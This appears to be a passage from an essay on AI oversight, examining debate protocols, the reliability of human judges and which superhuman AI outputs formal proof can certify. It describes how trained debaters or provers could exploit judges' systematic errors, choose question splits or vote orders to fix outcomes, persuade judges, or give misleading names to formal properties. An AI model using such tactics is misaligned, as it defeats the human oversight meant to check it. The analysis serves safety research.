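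Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, the people who talked to the chatbot least were right most often. They may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. This strategy raises scores, but it does not help people catch an AI system's errors on questions beyond their own knowledge.

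All these experiments had an answer key. Nobody could have marked the verdicts against one if the question were whether a clause is fair.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose each judge errs at random on 10 percent of questions. A majority of three independent judges errs on 2.8 percent, and a majority of nine on less than 0.1 percent. Now suppose all judges also underrate the harm done by clauses that take effect only after many years, and always get questions about them wrong. If these questions make up 5 percent of the total, one judge errs on 14.5 percent overall, a majority of three on 7.7 percent and a majority of nine on 5.1 percent. Adding more judges cannot bring the error rate below 5 percent.

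*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, suggests a rule for errors of this kind. Bob, who disputes Alice's claim, may overrule the judge on a small share ε of possible questions, and Alice wins only if her argument survives his changes. If ε is 1 percent and judges err on 5 percent of questions, Bob can correct them on at most a fifth of the long-delayed clauses, and Alice can build her case on the others. The reasoning behind the rule is still valid, but it assumes that judges err on no more than 1 percent of questions, so here it guarantees nothing about the verdict.

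The share also depends on who chooses the questions. Long-delayed clauses might be one in a thousand of the clauses that lawyers normally read, which is well within the limit. A debater who has learned in training that judges get them wrong will steer the debate towards them, and they may become half of the clauses the judges see. The post points out that researchers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the same effect when AI agents do safety research, because training removes the mistakes that human reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch.

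One reader of the post asked how anybody could measure ε for questions with no known answers. The reply offered two methods. Researchers could give some of the questions to larger teams with more time and expertise, and count how often the quick answers differ. Or they could raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it slightly. The first method finds errors due to haste or ignorance, but not errors the larger team would also make. The second measures how much error-correction the protocol can include and still be useful, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

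### Small answers and large questions

Even if three judges are each perfectly consistent, their answers to small questions can be inconsistent when combined. Suppose all three accept that a clause is unfair if it is both hidden in the small print and harmful to the customer.

| | Hidden? | Harmful? | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
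| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The clause counts as unfair if the protocol combines the majority answers about the parts, but fair if it uses the direct answer to the large question. A prover who is free to divide up the question can therefore choose whichever procedure favours it.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate and similar methods also do not yet have a good way to combine correlated evidence, such as papers that share a faulty dataset. A debater might also define a term differently from one sub-claim to the next, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. For example, "harmful" could mean "costs the customer money" in one sub-claim and "leaves the customer worse off than having no insurance" in another. A judge who sees only one sub-claim cannot notice the change. Some debate protocols let the opponent question a debater about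 such inconsistencies, but the prover-estimator protocol does not.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that writers on morality move, without explanation, from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. Philosophers usually take him to mean that no logically valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. If this is right, we can't avoid the need for judges by proving conclusions about values from facts alone.

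In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior tested this principle with an apparent counterexample. From "the pump is running" it follows that "the pump is running or the owner ought to pay compensation", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. The conclusion contains an "ought", but it would follow equally well with "ought not", so it gives the owner no guidance. Most philosophers conclude that the principle needs careful wording, not that facts alone can establish what people ought to do.

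The gap does not imply that judgements about values are arbitrary, or that they can't be true. It doesn't make proof useless in ethics either. Here is a valid argument about the cooling system:

1. Nobody should expose neighbours to a yearly risk of death above one in a million merely to save money.
2. Running the plant with a single open valve exposes the neighbours to a yearly risk of one in 100,000, and its only purpose is to save money.
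3. So nobody should run the plant with a single open valve.

Lean could check this argument, and if it took a million steps, an interactive proof might spare the verifier from following them all. The first premise is then part of the trusted base, like the rules of the logic. Anyone who cannot accept the conclusion must give up a premise. A prover could similarly show that a company's ten stated principles contradict one another, which would be useful to know before anyone relied on them.

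Consulting human judges inside the protocol establishes only that they would call the clause unfair. Concluding that the clause is unfair, or that the insurer ought to drop it, requires a further premise that connects their verdict with unfairness. Philosophers have defended two quite different versions of that premise.

### Evidence of value, or its source

On one view, a judgement is evidence of what is valuable, as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature, so something can be unfair even if everybody thinks it is fair. For centuries many people judged slavery acceptable, and most of us now say that they were mistaken, not that slavery became wrong when opinions changed. On this view it makes sense to ask for accurate judges, but their accuracy is very hard to measure. We can calibrate a thermometer in melting ice, but we can check a judgement of fairness only against other judgements,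 which may share the same fault.

On the other view, judgement makes something valuable. A joke is funny because people are disposed to laugh at it, and it would be odd to call a joke hilarious if nobody could ever find it funny. Perhaps fairness is similar. If so, the judges cannot all be wrong in the ordinary way, which seems to help a protocol that relies on them.

It is hard to say which human value judgement should be trusted, because people's judgements change. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes alignment as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer, but an AI system can change those preferences. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically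 ten months later, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A person's judgement can therefore depend on whether it is taken before the conversation, just after it or the following year. If the judgement just after the conversation decides what is valuable, a prover can make its claim true by persuading the judge of it. Soundness would not protect against this, because it only rules out accepting false claims, and any claim the judge was persuaded of would be true.

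Always preferring the earlier opinion would be no better, because people often change their minds for good reasons. A customer may think a clause fair until somebody explains what it does. Defenders of the second view therefore usually say that the judgement that counts is the one people would make if they were well informed, calm and free from manipulation. That answer is plausible, but nobody can consult such people. The actual judges' answers are again only evidence, here of what they would say under better conditions. The definition also relies on distinguishing informing people from manipulating them, which is partly a value judgement too. For example, it is hard to say whether giving somebody a large number of true but carefully selected facts informs or manipulates them.

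The two views have much the same implications for a protocol, because both treat the answer a judge gives at the time as fallible. They differ over what would count as an improvement. On the first view, judges improve by seeing more of what was already true. On the second, they improve by changing their minds in ways they would themselves accept, so researchers can at least ask them whether they accept a change.

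### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the best-known account of how people can improve their judgements without known correct answers to check them against. A person starts with firm judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

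Someone who chose programme A in the first wording of the disease problem and programme B in the second can begin by recognising that both wordings describe the same programmes. If she also accepts the principle that wording should not matter when lives are at stake, she has to give up one of her choices. A prover could help, because finding the conflict is a formal task and she can check the result herself.

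But she can become consistent by giving up either choice. She could decide that saving 200 people for certain is better than gambling, or that it is wrong to condemn 400 people when there is a chance of saving everyone. If she considers the arguments for caution first, she may settle on A and then find the arguments for B weak. Two reasonable people can therefore reach different equilibria, and the same person might reach a different one if she heard the same arguments in another order. An AI system that selects the cases and their order could lead her to a particular equilibrium without making any false statements.

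Reaching equilibrium also takes years of reflection, so a protocol that allows ten minutes for a verdict cannot obtain it. Its designers have to hope that a quick answer to a small question predicts the answer people would reach after reflection.

### A majority that contradicts itself

Different people's considered judgements may still conflict. Suppose three residents have to decide about the plant. The first works there and wants it to run cheaply. The second wants it to run, but only if it is safe. The third thinks it wastes money and wants it closed, but if it must run, she wants it run as cheaply as possible.

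| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | One valve | Both valves | Close it |
| Resident 2 | Both valves | Close it | One valve |
| Resident 3 | Close it | One valve | Both valves |

Residents 1 and 3 prefer one valve to both, residents 1 and 2 prefer both valves to closing the plant, and residents 2 and 3 prefer closing the plant to running it with one valve. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each resident has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

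A protocol that splits the decision into two votes can produce any of the three results, depending on which options the residents compare first. If they first compare both valves with closure, both valves win, and then lose to one valve. If they first compare one valve with closure, closure wins, and then loses to both valves. If they first compare one valve with both, one valve wins, and then loses to closure. A prover who chooses the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome, even though everyone answers honestly and nobody changes their mind.

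Other voting rules avoid the cycle but have other drawbacks. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The group must prefer one option to another when everybody does, its preference between two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may always get their way. People have to decide which condition to relax, and that decision is another value premise. They can decide publicly and in advance, so that the prover has no say, but no protocol can prove that they chose correctly.

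### The case for studying the judges

Defenders of debate have long known that it depends on the judges. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in 2019 that AI safety needs social scientists for this reason. Researchers could start experiments before AI systems could debate well, by having people play the debaters as well as the judge. If debate failed with most judges, experiments might show that some people were better judges or that training helped. If nothing helped, it would be better to find out early.

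Such experiments have already changed the theory. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. She found and fixed a series of flaws in the rules until she reached obfuscated arguments, which she could not fix. Mathematicians then spent years designing protocols to deal with them.

Buhl and colleagues turned the assumption about judges into an explicit condition, which they call "good human input". Their paper sketches an argument a company could use to show that an AI system doing its research is safe. One part of the argument requires that people's systematic errors are limited, and another that the model simulating those people adds few of its own. They suggest running trial debates to test the first. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, although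 good judgement there may not carry over to other subjects. Elsewhere they could look for known biases, but this could miss biases nobody knows about. Debaters might also be allowed to block questions that people tend to get wrong. Pfau writes in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that separating the assumptions lets many researchers work on them at the same time.

The condition is more modest than it sounds, because the argument covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, not those that involve value judgements. Buhl and colleagues expect moral and emotional bias to be rarer on such questions, but still think good human input will be among the hardest parts to secure. Theirs is the most detailed defence of debate considered here, and they do not claim in it that human value judgements can be the trusted part, only that people may judge some technical questions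 well enough and that AI systems which answer those honestly could help with the rest.

Irving had become more cautious by 2026, when he left UK AISI and co-founded Resolution, a research organisation. He told 80,000 Hours that none of the current methods of supervising stronger AI systems definitely works at scale. He argued that present experiments provide little evidence about the hardest case, because today's models cannot sustain more than a few turns of adversarial argument. He compared a fixed judge to a weak opponent at the board game Go, because a program that trains only against a weak player learns tricks that beat that player and becomes worse at the game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites related evidence from four oversight games, including debate, in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

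Irving also said that people will not be able to specify a superintelligent system's goals precisely before it is too late, but he hopes they won't need to. If a system is close enough to good behaviour, and each generation helps to correct the next, the errors might shrink instead of growing. He would combine oversight methods such as debate with research on how models learn and on their *personas*, the bundles of related character traits that models pick up from human writing. Human judgement would then only have to be good enough to point the process in the right direction. An interactive proof requires more than that of its trusted parts, and nobody has yet shown that the process Irving describes converges.

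### Experiments that could change minds

The disagreement is partly about how people behave, and better experiments could narrow it. Researchers might ask two large, varied panels the same several hundred questions about whether contract clauses are fair, giving each panel weeks to deliberate, expert help and advocates for both sides. Other judges would answer the same questions after a short debate between AI systems trained to win, with the sides assigned at random. If the judges disagreed with the panels no more often than the panels disagreed with each other, and this remained true as the debaters became stronger, sceptics who think that clever provers will mislead any judge should become less confident. If the judges and panels disagreed more as the debaters became stronger, defenders should conclude that training will make the problem worse.

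A sceptic could still object that the slow panels share a bias, and this experiment could not rule that out. The experiment would at least separate people who doubt that judges can resist persuasion from those who doubt that even careful judges know what is fair.

Another test would give the same large question to two provers who break it into smaller questions in different ways. If honest answers to the smaller questions regularly led to opposite conclusions, then accurate small answers would not be enough to settle the large question. Defenders would then have to let people decide beforehand how to divide the question, which would bring back much of the work of writing a specification.

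For those who think that judgement creates value, the important evidence would be whether the judges stood by their verdicts after learning more about the debate. Researchers could show them the instructions that the AI debaters had received, the arguments that the debaters had left out and the points at which the judges had changed their minds. If most of the judges then withdrew their verdicts, even somebody who holds that a clause is fair because people judge it fair would have reason to disregard the original verdicts.

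## Which superhuman AI conclusions can be stated formally

An AI system that was better than people at most things would produce theorems, programs, forecasts and advice, and people would want to check all of them. A proof, whether interactive or written in Lean, can certify an output only if the output meets five conditions.

1. Exact: the output has a formal statement, so a machine could check a proof of it.
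2. Readable: people can read that statement and endorse it as meaning what they take it to mean.
3. Wanted: the statement is what they want to know.
4. Provable: an honest prover can produce the proof at a feasible cost.
5. Trusted data: people have good reason to trust any data that the proof uses.

An output that fails a test may still be true and useful, but part of it needs support other than proof. The table lists the first test, in this order, that each kind of output typically fails.

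| Output | A statement about it | First test it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics in familiar concepts | "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" | Often none, otherwise provable |
| Pure mathematics in an AI's own concepts | A theorem whose terms take thousands of lines to define | Readable |
| Software | "This program meets this specification" | Wanted |
| Chip design | "This processor always gives the result that its manual specifies" | Provable, for a whole processor |
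| Data analysis | "No cut-off is wrong for fewer than 10 percent of patients" | Trusted data |
| Scientific hypotheses | "In this model, the enzyme cuts DNA" | Wanted |
| Engineering designs | "Under these loads, no beam exceeds its rated stress" | Trusted data |
| Forecasts | "The inflation figure published in January will be above 3 percent" | Provable |
| Policy advice | "This option scores highest under the published rules" | Wanted |
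| Moral conclusions | "Eating animals is wrong" | Exact |

### What a more capable prover changes

A more capable AI system helps most with the work a proof requires. If the claim is only that a computation gave a particular result, that work is already manageable. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* describes Silvio Micali's proof system, in which the honest prover's work grows polynomially with the computation's running time. The verifier's work grows polynomially with only the number of digits in the time limit. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), engineers have built dozens of systems from related results.

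Formalising and verifying a result can also take less time than finding it. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Proving an exact count can take much more computation, as can proving that no better solution exists. The honest prover in sum-check has to count solutions, and researchers have long assumed that this takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed a faster algorithm. Inc. Russia reports that three complexity theorists will examine the proof, which OpenAI published with a Lean version. Two of them helped formulate the assumption in 1999. If the result holds, honest provers may be able to handle larger formulas, although a faster-than-exponential algorithm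 can still be too slow to use.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics passes more of the tests than any other subject, and the largest body of recent evidence comes from OpenAI. On 6 October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly all the published results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

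According to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), OpenAI counted Lean proofs for 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42 percent. The company calls the manuscripts "raw research data" and acknowledges that some of the results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts by then. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quoted Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs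 will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results that have no Lean proof.

Three withdrawals out of 722 do not show that the error rate is below one percent, because manuscripts that nobody has checked may also contain errors. Sending a random sample of the unformalised manuscripts to referees would give a much better estimate. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

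Even when a Lean proof exists, someone still has to check what it proves. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed the release and recorded the Lean status of groups of results. In one group, its first pass found hundreds of Lean files for companion results but none for the headline theorem. In another, the formal statement covered only a symmetric case. Other groups had formal statements that looked faithful. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a collection of Lean files can pass without errors even when its central theorem depends on "sorry", a placeholder that lets a user skip a proof. The paper describes a tool that checks for such gaps mechanically and uses a language model only to compare statements. If the language model makes a mistake, the tool may misjudge how faithful a statement is, but it will not report an unproved result as proved.

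*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites Kallel and El Louadi, who found that in another release of AI-written results, the statements people must check are a small fraction of the formal proof, as they are for Fermat's Last Theorem. In August OpenAI had published ten results with Lean proofs in a document that is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of that set in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a stronger commitment than it made for the October release.

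AI systems can also formalise research papers more faithfully than the worst benchmark results suggest. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalised 20 papers, and four experts judged 473 of its 494 statements faithful. Lean had also accepted the 21 statements that the experts did not judge faithful.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) illustrates that proving a statement and writing the right one are still separate skills. By 2 October 2026, the best AI prover had proved 40 of the dataset's 50 theorems, which come from a leading mathematics journal, using the formal statements supplied. But people had written and reviewed those statements by hand, and a later audit by AI models found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the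 theorem was false. The audit was therefore good evidence about the statements, although the people who ran it checked each finding themselves.

### Software and chips

A software specification is exact by definition, but it may not match what the customer wanted. Suppose a customer asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The customer also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times.

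Many benchmarks do not test whether an AI system can write a specification, because they supply a finished one. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 specifications and asked language models to write a program and a proof for each. The models succeeded on 82 percent in Dafny, a language in which automatic solvers complete much of the proof, and on 27 percent in Lean.

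VERINA, another benchmark from 2025, scores the skills separately on 189 tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o4-mini did best in the first published results. With one attempt at each task, it wrote correct code for 61.4 percent, a specification that was neither too loose nor too strict for 51.0 percent, and a valid proof for 3.6 percent. The last figure is surely out of date, given how many journal theorems AI systems can now prove. Models have probably become better at writing specifications too, but a higher proof score is not evidence of that.

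Chip designers start with an unusually good specification, because a processor's manual states what each instruction should do. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly because a table in the chip was missing five entries. The error cost Intel about $475 million. Nobody can test a multiplier on all 10³⁸ or so pairs of 64-bit numbers, but a proof can cover them all. Chip makers now use formal proof for arithmetic circuits.

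A whole processor is much harder to verify because it works on many instructions at once, and the proof has to cover every way they can interfere with one another. Better AI provers should make this easier. But buyers would still want assurances that aren't in the manual, such as a guarantee that timing doesn't leak one program's secrets to another. The designers' predictions of speed and heat would also still depend on measurements of real transistors.

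### Models that prove their own answers

Lean can check proofs about anything its language can express. For a single narrow task, developers can instead train a model to prove to a simple verifier that each of its answers is correct. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum call this a *self-proving model*. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, they trained one to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000.

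The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. Along with this answer, the model must supply two integers, such as −1 and 3, for which 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the sum, so no common divisor is greater than 6. A model that answers 3 cannot pass, because any sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

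A small language model gave the right answer about 99 percent of the time. After the model was trained on examples of successful proofs, the verifier accepted its proofs 60 percent of the time. Rewarding the model for each accepted proof raised this to 78 percent. Another version, trained on proofs with the intermediate steps written out, reached 96 percent.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the guarantee's soundness holds against every prover, but its success rate is an average over a distribution of questions. A user of the divisor model will never accept a wrong answer, but she may get no proof for the question she cares about.

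Computers already find greatest common divisors almost instantly with Euclid's algorithm, so the experiment only tested a way of training models. *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes that self-proving models rely on verifiers designed by hand. For each new task, somebody has to find an equivalent of the two multipliers, and nobody knows what that would be for a claim like "this contract is fair".

### Claims that depend on the world

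An analysis of a dataset can be as exact as a theorem, and a proof can cover every calculation in it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* also mentions a "proof of learning", which certifies that somebody trained a model on particular data. But neither proof shows that the data are accurate, for example that a hospital recorded its deaths correctly. The verifier in the protocols of *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* draws her own random examples, but she still has to trust their source.

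Scientific hypotheses usually can't be stated formally without changing what they claim. Biologists can write a model of an enzyme and prove what happens in it, but someone proposing a new hypothesis about the enzyme wants to know whether the model is right. They could make the claim exact by changing it to "the file that the laboratory signs on Friday will record a cut", but that would be a claim about the file rather than the enzyme. They have to rely on experiments, including tests of a sample of predictions.

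Engineers mostly use models that others have tested for a century or more, so a proof that no beam exceeds its rated stress in such a model is close to what the client wants to know. The proof is only as reliable as the figures for the beams and the loads, which someone has to measure.

For some forecasts, the published figure is what people want to know. A pension fund whose payments rise with the official inflation rate needs to know that rate, even if the statisticians have miscalculated it. Anyone can check in January whether the rate was above 3 percent, but before then no prover can supply a proof, however much computing power it has. If an AI system gives a 70 percent chance that the rate will be above 3 percent, no single result can refute that forecast, and people have to judge the system by its record over many forecasts.

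Policy advice can look more exact than it is. Governments often publish rules for comparing options by adding up their costs and benefits at stated prices. Given the data, arithmetic then determines which option scores highest. But it does not show that the prices are right, including those assigned to a human life and an hour lost in traffic.

A moral conclusion such as "eating animals is wrong" usually has no formal statement that the people who disagree about it would accept. A philosopher who thinks that only suffering matters would define "wrong" differently from one who thinks that animals have rights. A proof that uses one definition would give a philosopher who rejects that definition no reason to accept the conclusion.

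### Results in concepts that people cannot read

The tests are harder to apply when an AI system invents its own concepts. Mathematicians do this too. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) gives the example of Andrew Wiles, who had to develop many new tools to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. In May, François Charton of AxiomMath told the magazine that such theory building was "completely out of reach right now" for AI. By October, *What the Machine Invented* was already looking for new mathematical tools in OpenAI's release.

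Unfamiliar concepts do little harm if they appear only in the proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems. If a theorem has a Lean proof and a readable statement, such a reader can know that it is true without knowing why. He misses the insight, which is often what mathematicians want most, but an engineer can use the theorem without it.

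The problem is more serious when the concepts appear in the statement itself. Suppose an AI system proves that every "calm" power network keeps working after the loss of any two power lines, but the definition of "calm" is 40,000 lines of code. The theorem is exact and Lean accepts it, but nobody can tell which networks it covers, and it may cover only networks with no customers. Lean also doesn't check whether a property's name fits its definition, so the AI system could have called the property "safe", and a hurried reader would have thought she understood it.

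The best remedy is to ask for a consequence in familiar terms. For example, the city's engineers can ask for a proof that their network survives the loss of any two lines. "Calm" then appears only in the proof, and the engineers don't need to understand it. If the AI system can't derive any consequence that people can understand, the engineers have no practical reason yet to rely on the theorem.

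People can also explore the concept through examples. They might ask the AI system to prove that a network of ten stations with a line between every two is calm, and that a single chain of stations is not calm. They would learn a little from each answer about what "calm" covers. With enough effort, some may learn to use the concept, as students today learn complex numbers, which puzzled mathematicians for centuries. But some concepts may be too complicated for any person to learn.

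Another idea is to train a translator. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes that one model solve a problem and a second rewrite the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. The translation counts as faithful if its answer matches the solver's, which is easy to check when the answer is a number. If the answer is a statement about calm networks, somebody still has to decide whether the translation means the same thing.

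Some concepts have no written definition. A neural network that predicts when alloys will break may rely on an internal quantity that nobody has named. The claim that this quantity is above 0.8 for a certain alloy is exact, because the network is a program. The claim can also be proved with a "proof of inference", which *Neural Interactive Proofs* describes as certifying that a given model produced a given output from a given input. But to learn what the claim means, a metallurgist would have to break alloys with high and low values and compare the results.

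### Advice to build a flood barrier

Most advice about large decisions combines several of these kinds of claim. Suppose an AI system advises a town to build a seven-metre wall along its river. The wall would cost £400 million, including compensation for 120 households that would have to move. The system estimates that a major flood has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year and would cause £2 billion of damage, all of which the wall would prevent. Over 50 years, the expected saving is 50 × 0.005 × £2 billion, or £500 million. Ignoring interest, the expected saving exceeds the cost by £100 million.

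A machine can check the load calculation. Water six metres deep pushes on each metre of the wall's length with a force of about 177 kilonewtons, the weight of 18 tonnes. To find out how the wall bends, engineers divide it into small pieces and solve perhaps a million equations. The town can put the AI system's solution into the equations and see whether they hold, without solving them again. For problems about large systems of equations that are harder to check, *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) gives interactive protocols in which an honest prover always convinces the verifier.

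The flood model is an assumption. If the river records cover 80 years, they provide little direct evidence about a flood expected once in 200 years, so the model has to extrapolate, and the climate may change as well. A proof for a depth of six metres does not cover a flood of seven metres, when the water would push 36 percent harder and its tendency to tip the wall over would be 59 percent greater.

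Somebody has to measure the strength of the soil. Suppose each metre of the wall presses down with 400 kilonewtons. If friction with the ground can resist 60 percent of that, or 240 kilonewtons, the wall stays in place. If the wall rests on soft clay that can resist only 40 percent, or 160 kilonewtons, the water will push it aside, even though the calculation of how it bends is correct. Engineers drill boreholes to look for soft clay, but they can miss a layer that lies between two holes. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the floodwall on the 17th Street Canal gave way before the water reached its top. Investigators concluded that its designers had overestimated the strength of the soil.

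The last part is a judgement about the 120 households. The net saving of £100 million comes to about £830,000 per household. Residents who accept all the other figures should still oppose the wall if they think forcing a household to leave is worse than losing that much money on top of the compensation, and should support it if they think it is less bad.

The advice needs all four parts, so it can be no better supported than the weakest one. Suppose the town is 99.9999 percent sure of the load calculation, 95 percent sure of the soil, 80 percent sure of the flood model, and 60 percent sure that residents would accept the trade after hearing all sides. The chance that all four parts hold is then at most 60 percent. It is about 46 percent if the parts are independent, and could be as low as 35 percent if no two ever fail together. Making the load calculation certain would barely change these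 figures.

The town can also find out which inputs its decision is sensitive to. Once it accepts the other figures, a prover can establish how the verdict depends on the flood risk, because that is arithmetic. At a yearly risk of 0.4 percent, the wall only just pays for itself, leaving nothing to weigh against the loss of the homes. At 0.45 percent, about £420,000 is left for each household. A river expert who thinks the risk is 0.3 percent can then oppose the wall without any view about the households. A resident who would not force anyone out for a million pounds can accept the flood model and still oppose the wall.
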